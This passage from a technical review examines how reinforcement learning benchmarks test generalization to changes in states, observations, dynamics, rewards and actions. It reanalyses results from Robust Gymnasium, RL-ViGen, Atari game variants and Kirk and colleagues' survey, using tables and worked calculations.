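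*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) lets researchers control the task. In this grid world, they can freely combine the rules and goals that make up each task, which the agent can't see, so they could hold out particular combinations of familiar rules. *XLand-100B* (2024) describes four ready-made sets of a million tasks each, ordered from "trivial" to "high" diversity. XLand-MiniGrid is designed for meta-reinforcement learning, so zero-shot tests would require a different protocol.

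*Kinetix* (2024) offers a generator of random physics puzzles, 74 hand-designed levels and a graphical editor for making more. Researchers can set the number of objects of each type in a scene. The agent receives a list of objects rather than a fixed-size input, so an agent trained on small scenes can also act in larger ones. Researchers can therefore test directly whether it extrapolates to more objects, and can generate varied scenes at each size.

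## Which kinds of change are hardest for trained agents

Kirk and colleagues rank tests by how hard they expect each to be for a trained agent. They take the ranking from a 2021 paper by Ke and colleagues, which separates ordinal factors, such as friction, from cardinal ones, such as texture. Suppose an agent trains on brick floors with frictions from 0.5 to 1, and on grass only with frictions above 0.8. The table shows the expected order of difficulty.

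| Expected difficulty | Kind of test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | Interpolation on an ordinal factor | Brick with a friction of 0.7 |
| 2 | Interpolation on a cardinal factor | Grass with a friction of 0.6 |
| 3 | Extrapolation on an ordinal factor | Brick with a friction of 0.3 |
| 4 (hardest) | Extrapolation on a cardinal factor | Sand |

For a cardinal factor, "interpolation" means that a familiar value occurs in a new combination.

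Kirk and colleagues add that a test gets easier with more training contexts, even if their range stays the same. It gets harder with every additional factor that is outside its training range or in a new combination. They describe the result as a partial order, which leaves some pairs of tests unranked, such as one friction value outside the range and a new combination of ten familiar values.

### The reasoning behind the order

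Kirk and colleagues argue mainly that training leaves out information the agent needs. An agent trained on a single level of NetHack may meet new creatures and objects in other levels, and nothing in its training determines how to deal with them. The same reasoning can support each step of the order. At a friction of 0.7, the agent has practiced on both sides of the test value. On grass at 0.6, it has trained with that floor and that friction, but not with both together. At 0.3, it can at most extrapolate a trend, and for sand it has no trend to extrapolate.

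The survey reports no experiment that tests this order, and it calls interpolation on ordinal factors only "likely" the easiest. Difficulty also depends on whether the changed factor affects the task, which the argument doesn't consider. If texture has no effect on movement, an agent that ignores the floor's appearance will do as well on sand as on brick, but a friction of 0.3 may require a different way of walking. Some changes make a task easier, as they did for Packer and colleagues' MountainCar agents.

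Several benchmarks compare kinds of change by training agents in one standard condition and then altering something. Nearly all of their tests are therefore extrapolation, so they can provide some evidence about the last two steps of the order but not the first two.

### Noise in observations, actions and rewards

The simplest comparison comes from Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark that Gu and colleagues published in 2025. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed its results for PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Without noise, the agent's return was 5,751. The table shows its return with random noise at two levels, given as standard deviations.

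| Where the noise enters | Noise of 0.10 | Noise of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, during the test | 901 | 616 |
| Actions, during the test | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards, during training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

Observation noise of 0.10 reduced the agent's return by 84%, and action noise of 0.10 reduced it by 34%. This does not show that observation changes are harder than action changes, because the two noise levels are not comparable. Motor commands in HalfCheetah range from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.10 is a twentieth of the full range. Observations include both joint angles and speeds. An error of 0.10 radians in an angle is almost 6 degrees, but an error of 0.10 radians per second hardly matters for a joint that turns at 10 radians per second.

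The policy can also amplify observation noise. Suppose that each motor command $u$ is a weighted sum of the robot's 17 observations, $u = \sum_i w_i o_i$, and that each observation has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The resulting noise in the command has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_{17}^2}.$$

If a policy computes each command as a weighted sum of its observations and every weight is 1, observation noise of 0.10 disturbs each command by about 0.41, roughly four times as much as action noise of 0.10. Observation noise of about 0.024 would have the same effect as the action noise. A neural network is not a simple weighted sum, but it can amplify errors in the same way. After a disturbed action, the agent can see where the robot really is and correct the error, whereas noisy observations interfere with the correction.

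Raising the noise from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the loss of return from 84% to 89% for observation noise and from 34% to 47% for action noise. Observation noise had already removed most of the return at 0.10, so its loss could not grow much. An experimenter could avoid this limit by finding, for each kind of noise, the level that reduces the agent's return by 20%. That would show how much of each kind the agent tolerates, though it would still not put the two on a common scale.

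The reward figures come from a different experiment, in which the researchers trained agents with noisy rewards and tested them without noise. They therefore compare three different policies. Adding noise only at test time would not change how a policy acts if it does not receive rewards as input. The 18% gain after training with noise of 0.10 might come from the noise's effect on learning or just from differences between training runs. Wibowo and colleagues draw no conclusions about statistical significance from these averages.

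### Colors, cameras, weather and robot arms

RL-ViGen, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, tests agents that learn from images. In its Adroit tasks, agents control a simulated robotic hand. They train in one scene with one camera and then face new colors and textures, moving backgrounds and lights, or a new camera position, angle and field of view. The table shows success rates in percent.

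| Method | End of training | Colors, easy | Colors, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89 | 62 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 | 60 | 71 | 16 |
| SRM | 67 | 59 | 37 | 61 | 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 42 | 23 | 42 | 10 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 22 |
| CURL | 86 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 61 | 23 |

Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training figures by reading points off published learning curves and averaging the last 10% of training, so percentage losses calculated from these figures are approximate. The test scores come directly from the benchmark.

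The best method depends on the kind of change. PIE-G scores 60 and SGQN 32 under hard color changes, but PIE-G scores 16 and SGQN 51 under hard camera changes. PIE-G uses an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, which show objects in many colors and surroundings. This may help it recognize a repainted object, but a new camera also moves the object to a different place in the image, and a hand that reaches for the old place will miss. SGQN trains an agent to rely on the pixels that matter most to its value estimates, which may be less useful when those pixels change color.

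The size of the change matters as much as its kind. All six methods scored at least as well under easy camera changes as under easy color changes. At the hard level, PIE-G, SRM and SVEA did much worse with camera changes than with color changes, while the other three still did better. In the last two steps of the proposed order, new textures should be harder than new camera angles, because textures have no natural order and camera angles do. This prediction held for nearly all methods at the easy level but only half of them at the hard level. However, nobody has matched the two difficulty scales, so a hard camera change may not be comparable to a hard color change.

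A change can make a trained agent fail even when it is irrelevant to the task. Repainting a table does not affect how the hand should move, yet it cut the success rates of VRL3 and CURL from about 90% to almost zero. Both methods were designed mainly to learn from less experience, not to be robust to new scenes. Their scores barely differ between easy and hard colors only because they had already failed at the easy level.

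A small percentage loss, like a small generalization gap, can be misleading. Under easy color changes, SRM lost about 12% of its training score and PIE-G about 24%, but PIE-G still succeeded more often (65% of the time versus 59%).

In RL-ViGen's driving tests, which use the CARLA simulator, agents train on highways and then face new weather and lighting or new roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. SVEA's return was about 90 in training and 98 under easy weather changes, but 22 under hard ones and 3.3 on new roads. Wibowo and colleagues put all of these changes in the starting-state category, so one category includes both changes that did not lower SVEA's return and changes that cut it almost to zero. Kirk and colleagues' definitions separate the weather from the roads but still group easy and hard weather together.

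In another set of tasks, researchers replaced the robot arm used in training but kept the command format the same. All seven methods lost between 75% and 84% of their return. Losses from new scenery varied more, from 30% to 90% at the easy level. Methods that help agents cope with new images seem to help little when the arm moves differently.

Many of these conditions change several properties at once, so a drop in score does not show which one caused it. *KAGE-Bench* (2026), a newer visual generalization benchmark, is designed around known axes of change.

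### Modified Atari games

Researchers chose the changes in these benchmarks. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) instead uses variants that game designers built for human players. Players selected a variant with switches on the Atari 2600 console, and each variant combined a few modifications. The paper covers all 32 variants of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road.

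Rusu and colleagues trained agents on each variant for 200 million steps, using an improved version of DQN called Rainbow-IQN. They also took the agents trained on the standard version of each game and tested them on every other variant without further training. To measure the effect of each modification, they used analysis of variance, a statistical method that compares two sources of differences in scores. Its main result is the ratio

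$$F = \frac{\text{variation explained by the modification}}{\text{variation among agents on the same variant}},$$

where each part is an average per degree of freedom, roughly per independent comparison. If a modification has no effect, $F$ is around 1. These are the values for Space Invaders:

| Modification | Agents trained on each variant | Agents trained on the standard game only |
|---|---|---|
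| The player's cannon is wider and easier to hit | 116 | 319 |
| Invaders are invisible | 1,001 | 208 |
| Bombs fall faster | 314 | 251 |
| Shields move | 126 | 117 |
| Bombs zigzag | 12 | 7 |

The modification that makes a game hardest to learn differs from the one that most affects an agent trained on the standard version. The largest effect came from invisible invaders for agents that trained with them, and from the wider cannon for agents that knew only the standard game. The wider cannon is one of the less noticeable changes on the screen, but an agent that learned to dodge with a narrow cannon will leave too little room for a wide one.

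The same kind of change can also matter in one game and not in another. In Space Invaders, agents that trained with invisible invaders scored much lower than agents that could see them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, agents trained with an invisible wall did about as well as those trained with a visible one. A plausible reason is that a Breakout player can keep going by following the visible ball, while a Space Invaders player has to aim at the invaders.

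In Freeway, denser traffic affected agents trained on the standard game more than any other modification, with an $F$ of 1,524, compared with 212 for randomizing the vehicles' speeds. Traffic densities can be ordered, while constant and random speeds cannot, so the order proposed by Kirk and colleagues would suggest that random speeds have the larger effect. But traffic density directly affects when it is safe to cross, and the designers did not try to make the two modifications equally large.

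Rusu and colleagues also found strong interactions, meaning that the effect of one modification depends on the others. Agents from the standard game had limited success on variants with several modifications, which supports Kirk and colleagues' claim about the number of changed factors. The statistical test alone does not establish that combinations are unusually hard. Suppose that faster bombs reduce a score of 1,000 to 800 and that invisible invaders reduce it to 700. If the losses added up, both together would give 500. If each modification removed the same share of the score as it does alone, they would give $1{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 560$. The test would treat the 60-point difference as an interaction, although neither modification has made the other worse.

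The study has other limitations. It uses raw scores to analyze agents trained on the standard game, so a lower score on a variant may reflect poor transfer, or the variant may offer fewer points or be harder for every agent. Rusu and colleagues also kept the best three agents for each variant from a search over training settings, but their statistical test assumes independent runs, so its results probably look more certain than they are.

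Most variants were designed to be harder for people, so a lower score on them does not always mean that an agent generalizes poorly. A simplified game is more informative, because an agent that does worse on an easier version must have been relying on something that the simplification removed. The timed version of Breakout comes close to such a test. The ball and paddle behave as usual, but the screen shows the time instead of the score, and the player has to clear only one wall instead of two. Agents trained on the standard game did better on this version than agents trained on it directly. Knowledge of the standard game evidently carried over, though the result may also mean that the agents trained on the timed version had learned poorly.

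### When the agent keeps learning

A change can be hard to handle at first but easy to adapt to with more training. Rusu and colleagues trained agents from the standard Atari games for another 10 million steps on each variant, a twentieth of the usual training. In most cases, these agents did better than both agents with no extra training and agents trained from scratch for the same 10 million steps.

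Wibowo and colleagues studied relearning in their grid world by training DQN, A2C and PPO for 250 episodes, changing one part of the environment or the agent's software, and continuing training for 150 more episodes. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The rows after the first give the average over the 150 episodes that followed each change.

| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
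|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| The agent's view shifts by one cell in each direction | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| Obstacles start to move | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| Rewards for steps, collisions and the goal change | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Software rounds the values that determine actions | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |

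No single order of difficulty fits all three algorithms. The shifted view was the worst change for DQN, but PPO handled it better than any other change except rounding. Moving obstacles were the worst change for PPO but reduced DQN's performance only a little. Several differences between algorithms are small compared with the considerable variation between runs.

Because the agents kept learning after each change, these figures don't measure zero-shot performance. PPO's success rate rose after the view shifted, but PPO was still improving when the shift came, and its success rate over the whole experiment was higher without any change. The right comparison is therefore with an agent trained for the same time in an unchanged environment. By that comparison, every change lowered every algorithm's success rate.

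The change in rewards shows the difference most clearly. If training had stopped at episode 250, the agents would have kept behaving the same way, so new rewards could not have affected how often they reached the goal. Apart from random variation, DQN's fall from 95.8% to 74.7% must therefore come from what it learned after that episode.

Wibowo and colleagues also report an "immediate shift impact", meant to capture performance before any relearning, but it is nearly uninformative in this experiment. They calculate the success rate as a moving average over the last 50 episodes, so the first episode after a change can lower it by at most $1/50 = 0.02$. The largest drop they report, for DQN with a new starting side, is exactly 0.02, which means only that all five runs failed in that one episode. To measure the zero-shot effect, they would have to freeze each agent at episode 250 and test it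 for many episodes under the new condition.

They summarize relearning in a "shift adaptation score" from 0 to 1, which combines success after the change with the speed of recovery. DQN's success averaged 86.7% after the rounding and 80.4% after the obstacles started to move. But its adaptation score was lower with rounding, 0.756 against 0.837, because it ended the experiment at 77.2% success with rounding and 91.2% with moving obstacles. Which change is harder, even for one agent, therefore depends on whether the experimenter cares about average success after the change or final success.

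### Category, size and relevance

How hard a change is for a trained agent depends more on the size of the change, whether it affects what the agent should do, and how the agent was trained than on whether the change is in states, observations, dynamics or rewards. The evidence does not support a fixed ranking of these four categories. For example, PIE-G's success rate is 71% with a slightly different camera but 16% with a very different one, and both are changes in observations.

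Relevance and training can be separated by splitting the agent's loss into two parts. Let $\pi$ be the trained agent and $\pi_0$ a policy that knows the true state and was optimal in training. Let $R^*(c)$ be the best possible return in test context $c$, and write $\mathcal{R}(\pi, c)$ for the return of $\pi$ there. Then

$$R^*(c) - \mathcal{R}(\pi, c) = \big[R^*(c) - \mathcal{R}(\pi_0, c)\big] + \big[\mathcal{R}(\pi_0, c) - \mathcal{R}(\pi, c)\big].$$

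The first bracket is the earlier measure of how much the best behavior has changed, and it does not depend on the agent's training. The second measures how far the agent falls short of the old best behavior, and this shortfall can depend heavily on training.

For new colors and cameras, the first bracket is zero because the hand and the objects behave as before. The Adroit agents' entire loss is therefore in the second bracket, which fits the large differences between methods. For a new robot arm, the first bracket can be large, and an agent without memory has little chance of reducing it. That would explain why seven methods all lost about the same share, but they may instead have failed because their designers had not prepared any of them for a new arm.

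The proposed order of difficulty, from ordinal interpolation to cardinal extrapolation, remains a reasonable default when an experimenter knows nothing else about a factor. It reflects how much information training provides about a test value, which matters most when the factor affects which behavior is correct.

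## Which kinds of change benchmarks test and which they leave out

Kirk and colleagues tried to list every environment usable for zero-shot tests and found 55. Their list shows which kinds of change were common in 2023 and which were rare. But an environment only limits which tests are possible. The evaluation protocol determines which test is run, and many environments allow tests that nobody has made standard.

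### Counting the survey's environments

Kirk and colleagues report in their text that states vary in 42 environments, observations in 29, rewards in 20 and dynamics in 19. Ten environments vary only the observations, nine vary only the states, and one, a set of continuous-control tasks called RWRL, varies only the dynamics. No environment varies only the rewards. Counting the rows in their table gives slightly different totals.

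| Environments with | Survey's text | Recount of its table |
|---|---|---|
| State variation | 42 | 43 |
| Observation variation | 29 | 29 |
| Reward variation | 20 | 21 |
| Dynamics variation | 19 | 19 |
| Exactly one kind | 20 | 20 |
| Several kinds | 34 | 35 |

The figures in the text add up to 54 environments, 20 with one kind of variation and 34 with several. All three mismatches disappear if the text leaves out one environment that varies only states and rewards. Eight environments do this, including BabyAI and Meta-World, so the figures are not enough to identify the missing one. The difference is too small to affect the survey's conclusions.

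The recount also shows which kinds of variation occur together.

| What varies | Number of environments |
|---|---|
| Observations only | 10 |
| States only | 9 |
| States and rewards | 8 |
| States and observations | 6 |
| States, dynamics and rewards | 5 |
| All four | 5 |
| States, observations and dynamics | 4 |
| States and dynamics | 3 |
| States, observations and rewards | 3 |
| Dynamics only | 1 |
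| Observations and dynamics | 1 |

Four functions can vary in 15 combinations, and 11 of these occur. The other four are missing because every environment that varies the rewards also varies the starting states. So do 17 of the 19 environments that vary the dynamics. If an agent scores badly in one of these environments, the cause could be the new goal or the new layout, unless the experimenter holds one of them fixed.

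Five environments vary all four functions, but according to Kirk and colleagues, only CausalWorld, a set of simulated robot tasks, makes it easy to test all four at once. CARL, by Benjamins and colleagues, is a collection of environments, none of which varies all four. TextWorld, a set of text games, would need considerable work to have a meaningful protocol, and it is unclear what observation variation means in a text game. MDP Playground would need similar work, and the developers of XLand never released it.

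### Which settings an experimenter can change

Testing interpolation requires a factor whose values have an order, such as friction, and testing a new combination requires at least two factors that the experimenter can set separately. An environment that lets the experimenter set only a seed can't test either. Kirk and colleagues record whether each environment's contexts consist of seeds, unordered values, ordered values or continuous values. The table counts continuous values as ordered.

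| Kind of variation | Seeds only | Unordered settings but no ordered ones | At least one ordered setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| Observation | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| Reward | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Dynamics | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| All 55 environments | 11 | 16 | 28 |

The counts in the last column are upper limits, because the survey lists settings for each environment as a whole and does not match each setting to the function it changes. For example, an environment with an adjustable number of objects and a list of textures would count in the last column for observation variation, although its textures have no order. Therefore, at most 12 of the 19 environments with dynamics variation allow an experimenter to interpolate between physical parameters.

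### The kinds of change in tests of methods

Kirk and colleagues also sorted methods for improving generalization by the kinds of variation researchers had tested them on. The table condenses their two tables. A method appears once for each kind of variation it was tested on, and variants that the survey lists together count as one method.

| Type of method | State | Observation | Dynamics | Reward | All kinds |
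|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation, which alters training images | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Programs that learn to build training levels | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A different training objective, such as the worst-case return | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Built-in assumptions about the task | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Regularization, which favors simpler policies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
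| Learning features that stay the same across contexts | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptation within the test | 6 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Better optimization during training | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 27 | 25 | 8 | 3 |

Rewards received the least attention. They account for 21 of the 112 variation labels on the survey's environments (19%), but only 8 of the 93 entries for a specific kind of variation (9%). Dynamics account for 17% of the labels but 27% of the entries. One likely reason is that researchers can change a robot's mass or friction in their own copy of a simulator without a ready-made benchmark. Those interested in moving robots from simulation to reality also have a reason to do so.

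The type of method depends strongly on the kind of change. Kirk and colleagues explain that data augmentation is mostly used on images because useful alterations are easiest to make there, and that programs that generate levels vary the states because this is the most intuitive choice. More than half of the entries for changes in dynamics are methods that adapt during the test, which fits the need to infer a hidden parameter such as a load.

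Of the eight entries for rewards, five are methods that adapt from experience, many of them over several episodes. Two others use pretrained language models to interpret new instructions. The last, a version of the planning algorithm MuZero, greatly improved on earlier results in Procgen, but its results on Meta-World's new tasks were less impressive. An entry in the table only shows that researchers evaluated a method, not that it worked or that the test contexts lay outside the training range.

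### Separating fresh samples from interpolation

A table of test protocols must distinguish fresh samples from interpolation. If training draws friction at random between 0.5 and 1, a new draw from the same range will almost always lie between two training values, so it fits both descriptions. A useful rule is to call a test interpolation only if the experimenter left a gap in the training range and tests inside it. Under this rule, the "interpolation" score of Packer and colleagues measures performance on fresh samples, because they trained and tested on the same random ranges.

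The same test context can also belong in different columns for different agents. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents on four simulated control tasks, each with two adjustable physical parameters, such as mass and friction. It tested the agents on 100 new contexts made by scaling these parameters by multipliers between 0.1 and 3.0.

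A standard PPO agent trained only with both multipliers at 1.0, so every other multiplier in the test is extrapolation for it, even though Usaratniwart and colleagues describe the range up to 3.0 as "in-distribution". A second PPO agent used domain randomization and trained on 26 contexts, the default and 25 random ones from the range, so the test contexts are new samples for it.

The third agent used their new method, GERS, and is harder to place. It also practiced only at 1.0, but with an altered reward function

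$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \nu^\top \phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the agent's observations and actions and $\nu$ is a list of weights. In each round, the method tries 60 sets of weights and trains a copy of the agent with each one. It then measures the average return of every copy in the 25 random contexts and continues from the copy with the best score. The learning algorithm never sees the states or actions from those 25 contexts, only the scores.

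Even so, the scores influence the final policy. Each evaluation takes 100 episodes, so 100 rounds with 60 copies use 600,000 episodes in the 25 contexts. Kirk and colleagues define the training set as the contexts that the learner may interact with to produce its policy, so the 25 contexts belong to it. The GERS agent is therefore also tested on fresh samples. This is not a test of reward variation, because the altered reward function is part of the method and the test uses the original rewards.

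On HalfCheetah, the standard agent averaged a return of 2,563, the GERS agent 3,992 and the agent with domain randomization 4,956. Returns varied widely across the five runs of each method, with standard deviations of 1,462, 619 and 1,759 respectively. Usaratniwart and colleagues note that they have not separated the benefit of the altered rewards from that of repeatedly picking the best of 60 copies.

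### The table of cells

The table combines protocols from the survey with later benchmarks and experiments. Italics mark environments that allow a test of that kind but whose usual protocols do not include it. The table is not based on a systematic search of the literature, so a dash means only that these sources contain no example.

| | Fresh samples | Interpolation across a gap | New combination | Extrapolation on one factor | Extrapolation on several factors |
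|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Procgen; MiniGrid; NetHack Learning Environment | *C-Procgen*; *Kinetix* | New mixtures of familiar objects (Duan and colleagues) | Goals farther away (Mustakim and Lehnert) | CoinRun at a higher difficulty |
| Observation | New scrambled encodings (Song and colleagues) | *Distracting Control Suite* | Robot under new pairings of shadow positions | New backgrounds in CarRacing; sensor noise in Robust Gymnasium | RL-ViGen; Distracting Control Suite |
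| Dynamics | Random physical parameters (Packer and colleagues) | Mass and damping between two training values (Jeen and colleagues) | Pole length with update interval (Benjamins and colleagues) | Action noise in Robust Gymnasium; one large multiplier (Usaratniwart and colleagues) | Extreme parameters (Packer and colleagues); two large multipliers (Usaratniwart and colleagues) |
| Reward | Alchemy | *Running at a target speed* | Color with shape, verb with object (Hill and colleagues) | New target speeds (Chapman and colleagues) | — |

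Some entries involve more than one row. Alchemy varies the states, dynamics and rewards together, and the usual protocol tests agents on held-out seeds. CompoSuite does not appear because its tasks combine changes from different rows. For example, a new pairing of a robot arm with an obstacle changes both the dynamics and the starting state.

Jeen and colleagues test two kinds of change with one training set. The usual mass and damping lie between the two training values, so testing there measures interpolation across a gap, while testing at twice the usual values measures extrapolation on both factors. This design saves computation because the experimenter can use the same trained agent for both tests.

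Researchers can use the same environment with different protocols, so its results can belong in different cells. Kirk and colleagues warn that small differences in protocol may favor one method over another, and they ask researchers to state exactly which protocol they use. They also recommend reporting a separate score for each type of test, for example in a radar chart. In 2023, few environments had the settings to support this, and even those would have required extra work to construct the test sets.

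### Observation tests with a single training context

Most visual benchmarks fall in the two extrapolation columns because they train agents with a single value for every factor, so any change at test time is extrapolation. The Distracting Control Suite, which changes colors, backgrounds and camera angles in simulated control tasks, trains agents in one standard scene and tests them in many altered ones. DMC-Remastered and KitchenShift do the same.

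The design imitates a robot that trains in one simulator and must then work in many real places. Kirk and colleagues considered the Distracting Control Suite the most complete of four related visual benchmarks, and reported that no method of the time could solve its hardest combinations of changes.

To test interpolation, an experimenter would only need to train with several camera angles on either side of the standard one and test at the angles in between. To test new combinations, they could train with a new camera under the old colors and with new colors under the old camera, then test with both changed. Unlike the usual protocol, both tests would show whether an agent trained with some visual variety can handle a little more. They would be less realistic, though, for someone with only one simulator scene.

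### Reward variation on its own

In the survey's environments, rewards vary only when the states do too. One reason is that describing each goal to the agent takes extra work. Goals that are easy to describe, such as a target position, also tend to be simple. Kirk and colleagues expect a trade-off between descriptions that agents can easily learn from and descriptions that are useful in practice. They call for benchmarks whose goals go beyond target states.

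A second likely reason is that a fixed scene allows few goals. If a room contains five objects and every instruction has the form "go to the object", there are only five goals. A designer who wants thousands of goals has to change the objects or their positions, which also changes the starting states.

A protocol can still isolate reward variation in an environment that varies other things. Chapman and colleagues' running task does so, because its contexts differ only in the target speed, which the agent observes. In BabyAI, an experimenter could keep one room fixed and change the instruction. If a benchmark has to include both new rooms and new goals, four scores can separate their effects. Suppose an agent succeeds at the following rates:

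| | Familiar goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rooms | 90% | 80% |
| New rooms | 75% | 40% |

The agent's score drops by 10 points when only the goals are new and by 15 when only the rooms are new, but by 50 when both are. If the experimenter reported only the combined score of 40%, readers might blame the new goals, although the agent handles these fairly well in familiar rooms.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function from human demonstrations. Kirk and colleagues note that the inferred reward function must be correct in contexts the demonstrations did not cover, and that the policy trained on it must work in new contexts. A benchmark that measures only the final policy does not show whether a failure came from a wrong reward function or from a policy that generalized poorly.

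Some tests of new rewards do not fit any of the columns. Touati and colleagues, for example, train agents without any rewards, so there is no training range that a new reward function could fall inside or outside.

### Dynamics with new combinations

Few protocols withhold combinations of physical parameters from training, probably because the usual way of varying them, domain randomization, allows every combination. Any value of one parameter can occur with any value of another because each is typically drawn separately from its own range. This makes sense for a policy meant to run on a real robot, because withholding some combinations makes it more likely that training leaves out the robot's own.

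Even so, a test can include new combinations by accident. Usaratniwart and colleagues describe scaling two parameters with "a coefficient multiplier", which could mean a separate multiplier for each parameter or one shared by both. The 25 random contexts spread over a square if the multipliers are separate, but lie on its diagonal if the multiplier is shared. The team also tested every agent on a 15 by 15 grid of contexts in which the two parameters vary separately. If the multiplier is shared, most of the grid within the training range would consist of new combinations.

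The distinction matters because physical parameters interact. Suppose the two parameters are mass and gravity. A robot with 0.1 times the usual mass under 3 times the usual gravity has 0.3 times its usual weight. On the diagonal, where both parameters have the same multiplier, a multiplier of 0.55 gives almost the same weight, since $0.55^2 \approx 0.30$. But the robot on the diagonal has 5.5 times as much mass as the first robot, so the same push accelerates it far less. An agent trained only on the diagonal could learn to judge from the robot's weight how hard to push, and this would fail for a low-mass robot under strong gravity.

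Kirk and colleagues found that most work on changes in dynamics concerned either transfer from simulation to reality or environments with other agents, whose behavior is part of the dynamics from one agent's point of view. They recommend looking for other kinds of variation in dynamics and asking whether they are worth studying.

### One factor outside its range, or several

Many benchmarks test agents with several factors outside their training ranges, but few also test them with only one factor outside. Without that comparison, we cannot tell from a low score whether the number of factors matters. RL-ViGen's Robosuite tasks, which Wibowo and colleagues analyze, come close to providing it because each difficulty level adds changes to the previous one. The easy level has new backgrounds, the medium level adds moving lights and a new color for the robot arm, and the hard level adds a moving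 video background.

PIE-G's return on these tasks was about 436 in training, then 305, 175 and 142 at the three levels. The return falls as changes accumulate, but the changes are always added in the same order. Moving lights alone might cause most of the drop at the medium level. Finding out would require testing each change separately as well as in combination.

Usaratniwart and colleagues' grid contains both types of test. Its multipliers run from 0.1 to 4.5, while the random contexts used in training stop at 3.0. If the 15 values are evenly spaced, ten of them lie within the range. The 225 contexts then divide as follows:

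| Position of the two parameters | Number of contexts |
|---|---|
| Both within the range | 100 |
| One outside | 100 |
| Both outside | 25 |

The GERS agents still earned high returns on most tasks when one parameter was above 3.0, but their returns dropped significantly when both were far above it. This supports Kirk and colleagues' expectation that tests get harder as more factors leave their training ranges.

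Part of the drop may be due to distance. With one multiplier at 4.5, a context lies 1.5 beyond the edge of the range. With both at 4.5, it lies $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1$ beyond the corner. To compare at equal distance, one test would set one multiplier at 4.5 and the other would set both at about 4.06. If the agent still did much worse with both multipliers outside the range, distance alone could not explain the difference.

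The reward row has no example with several factors outside their training ranges. A robot that has to run at a given speed in a given direction could provide one, if both the speed and the direction in the test were beyond those in training. Many goals, however, are a single choice from a list, which leaves only one factor to extrapolate.

### Learning from fixed datasets

The table assumes that the agent explores its training contexts itself, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns only from recorded runs. Kirk and colleagues noted that the offline benchmarks of the time did not test agents in contexts missing from the data. They suggested recording runs from 200 Procgen levels, training on the recordings and testing on all levels. In case this proved too difficult, they proposed an intermediate step of letting the agent practice briefly in the environment after learning from the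 recordings.

Later work, including the offline datasets for CompoSuite and the tests by Jeen and colleagues, has filled part of this gap.

An offline test score mixes two problems. The agent may have learned little even about its training contexts, or it may have learned them well and failed to generalize. Let $\pi_{\text{on}}$ be an agent that practiced in the training contexts and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ one that learned from recordings of them. Their difference in test return is

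$$\big[\text{training return of } \pi_{\text{on}} - \text{training return of } \pi_{\text{off}}\big] + \big[\text{GenGap}(\pi_{\text{off}}) - \text{GenGap}(\pi_{\text{on}})\big].$$

Suppose the agent that practiced earns 9 points in training and 7 in the test, and the offline agent earns 6 and 5. The offline agent's generalization gap is only 1 point instead of 2, but it still scores 2 points lower in the test because it was 3 points behind in training. Better generalization would not fix its main problem, which is the lower training score.

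The coverage of a recorded dataset also depends on both which contexts it includes and which actions it shows in each. An experimenter with a million recorded steps can spread them over 200 levels with 5,000 steps each, or over 2,000 levels with 500 steps each. An agent that collects its own data can return to a level it has not mastered, but an offline agent can learn only from the dataset.

In offline reinforcement learning, "distributional shift" often means that the learned policy visits states or chooses actions that are rare in the data. Wibowo and colleagues point out that this can happen when the environment has not changed, and they do not count it as a shift in their sense. A benchmark for offline distributional shift may therefore not test any of the four kinds of variation.

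### New actions

Contextual MDPs keep the set of actions fixed, so no row covers an agent that gains a new action at test time. Kirk and colleagues say that almost no work has relaxed this assumption. The exception they cite is a 2020 paper by Jain and colleagues, who set out the problem of generalizing to new actions and built several benchmarks for it.

A standard policy network has one output for each action, such as 15 outputs for Procgen's 15 inputs, so it has no output for a sixteenth. Jain and colleagues' method instead learns a representation of each action, a list of numbers $z_a$ that describes it, and a network that ranks the available actions. A simple version of such a policy would compute a score $f(o, z_a)$ for each action $a$ given the observation $o$, and choose actions with probability

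$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{f(o, z_a)}}{\sum_b e^{f(o, z_b)}},$$

where the sum runs over the actions available at that moment. A new action only needs a representation, and the network can then score it like any other.

The table's columns can also apply to actions. Suppose an agent trains by pushing the cart left or right with a strength of 0.5 or 1. A push to the right with strength 0.7 is interpolation, and one with strength 2 is extrapolation. If training instead included strong pushes only to the left and weak pushes only to the right, a strong push to the right would be a new combination. A different kind of action, such as braking, falls on neither the direction scale nor the strength scale.

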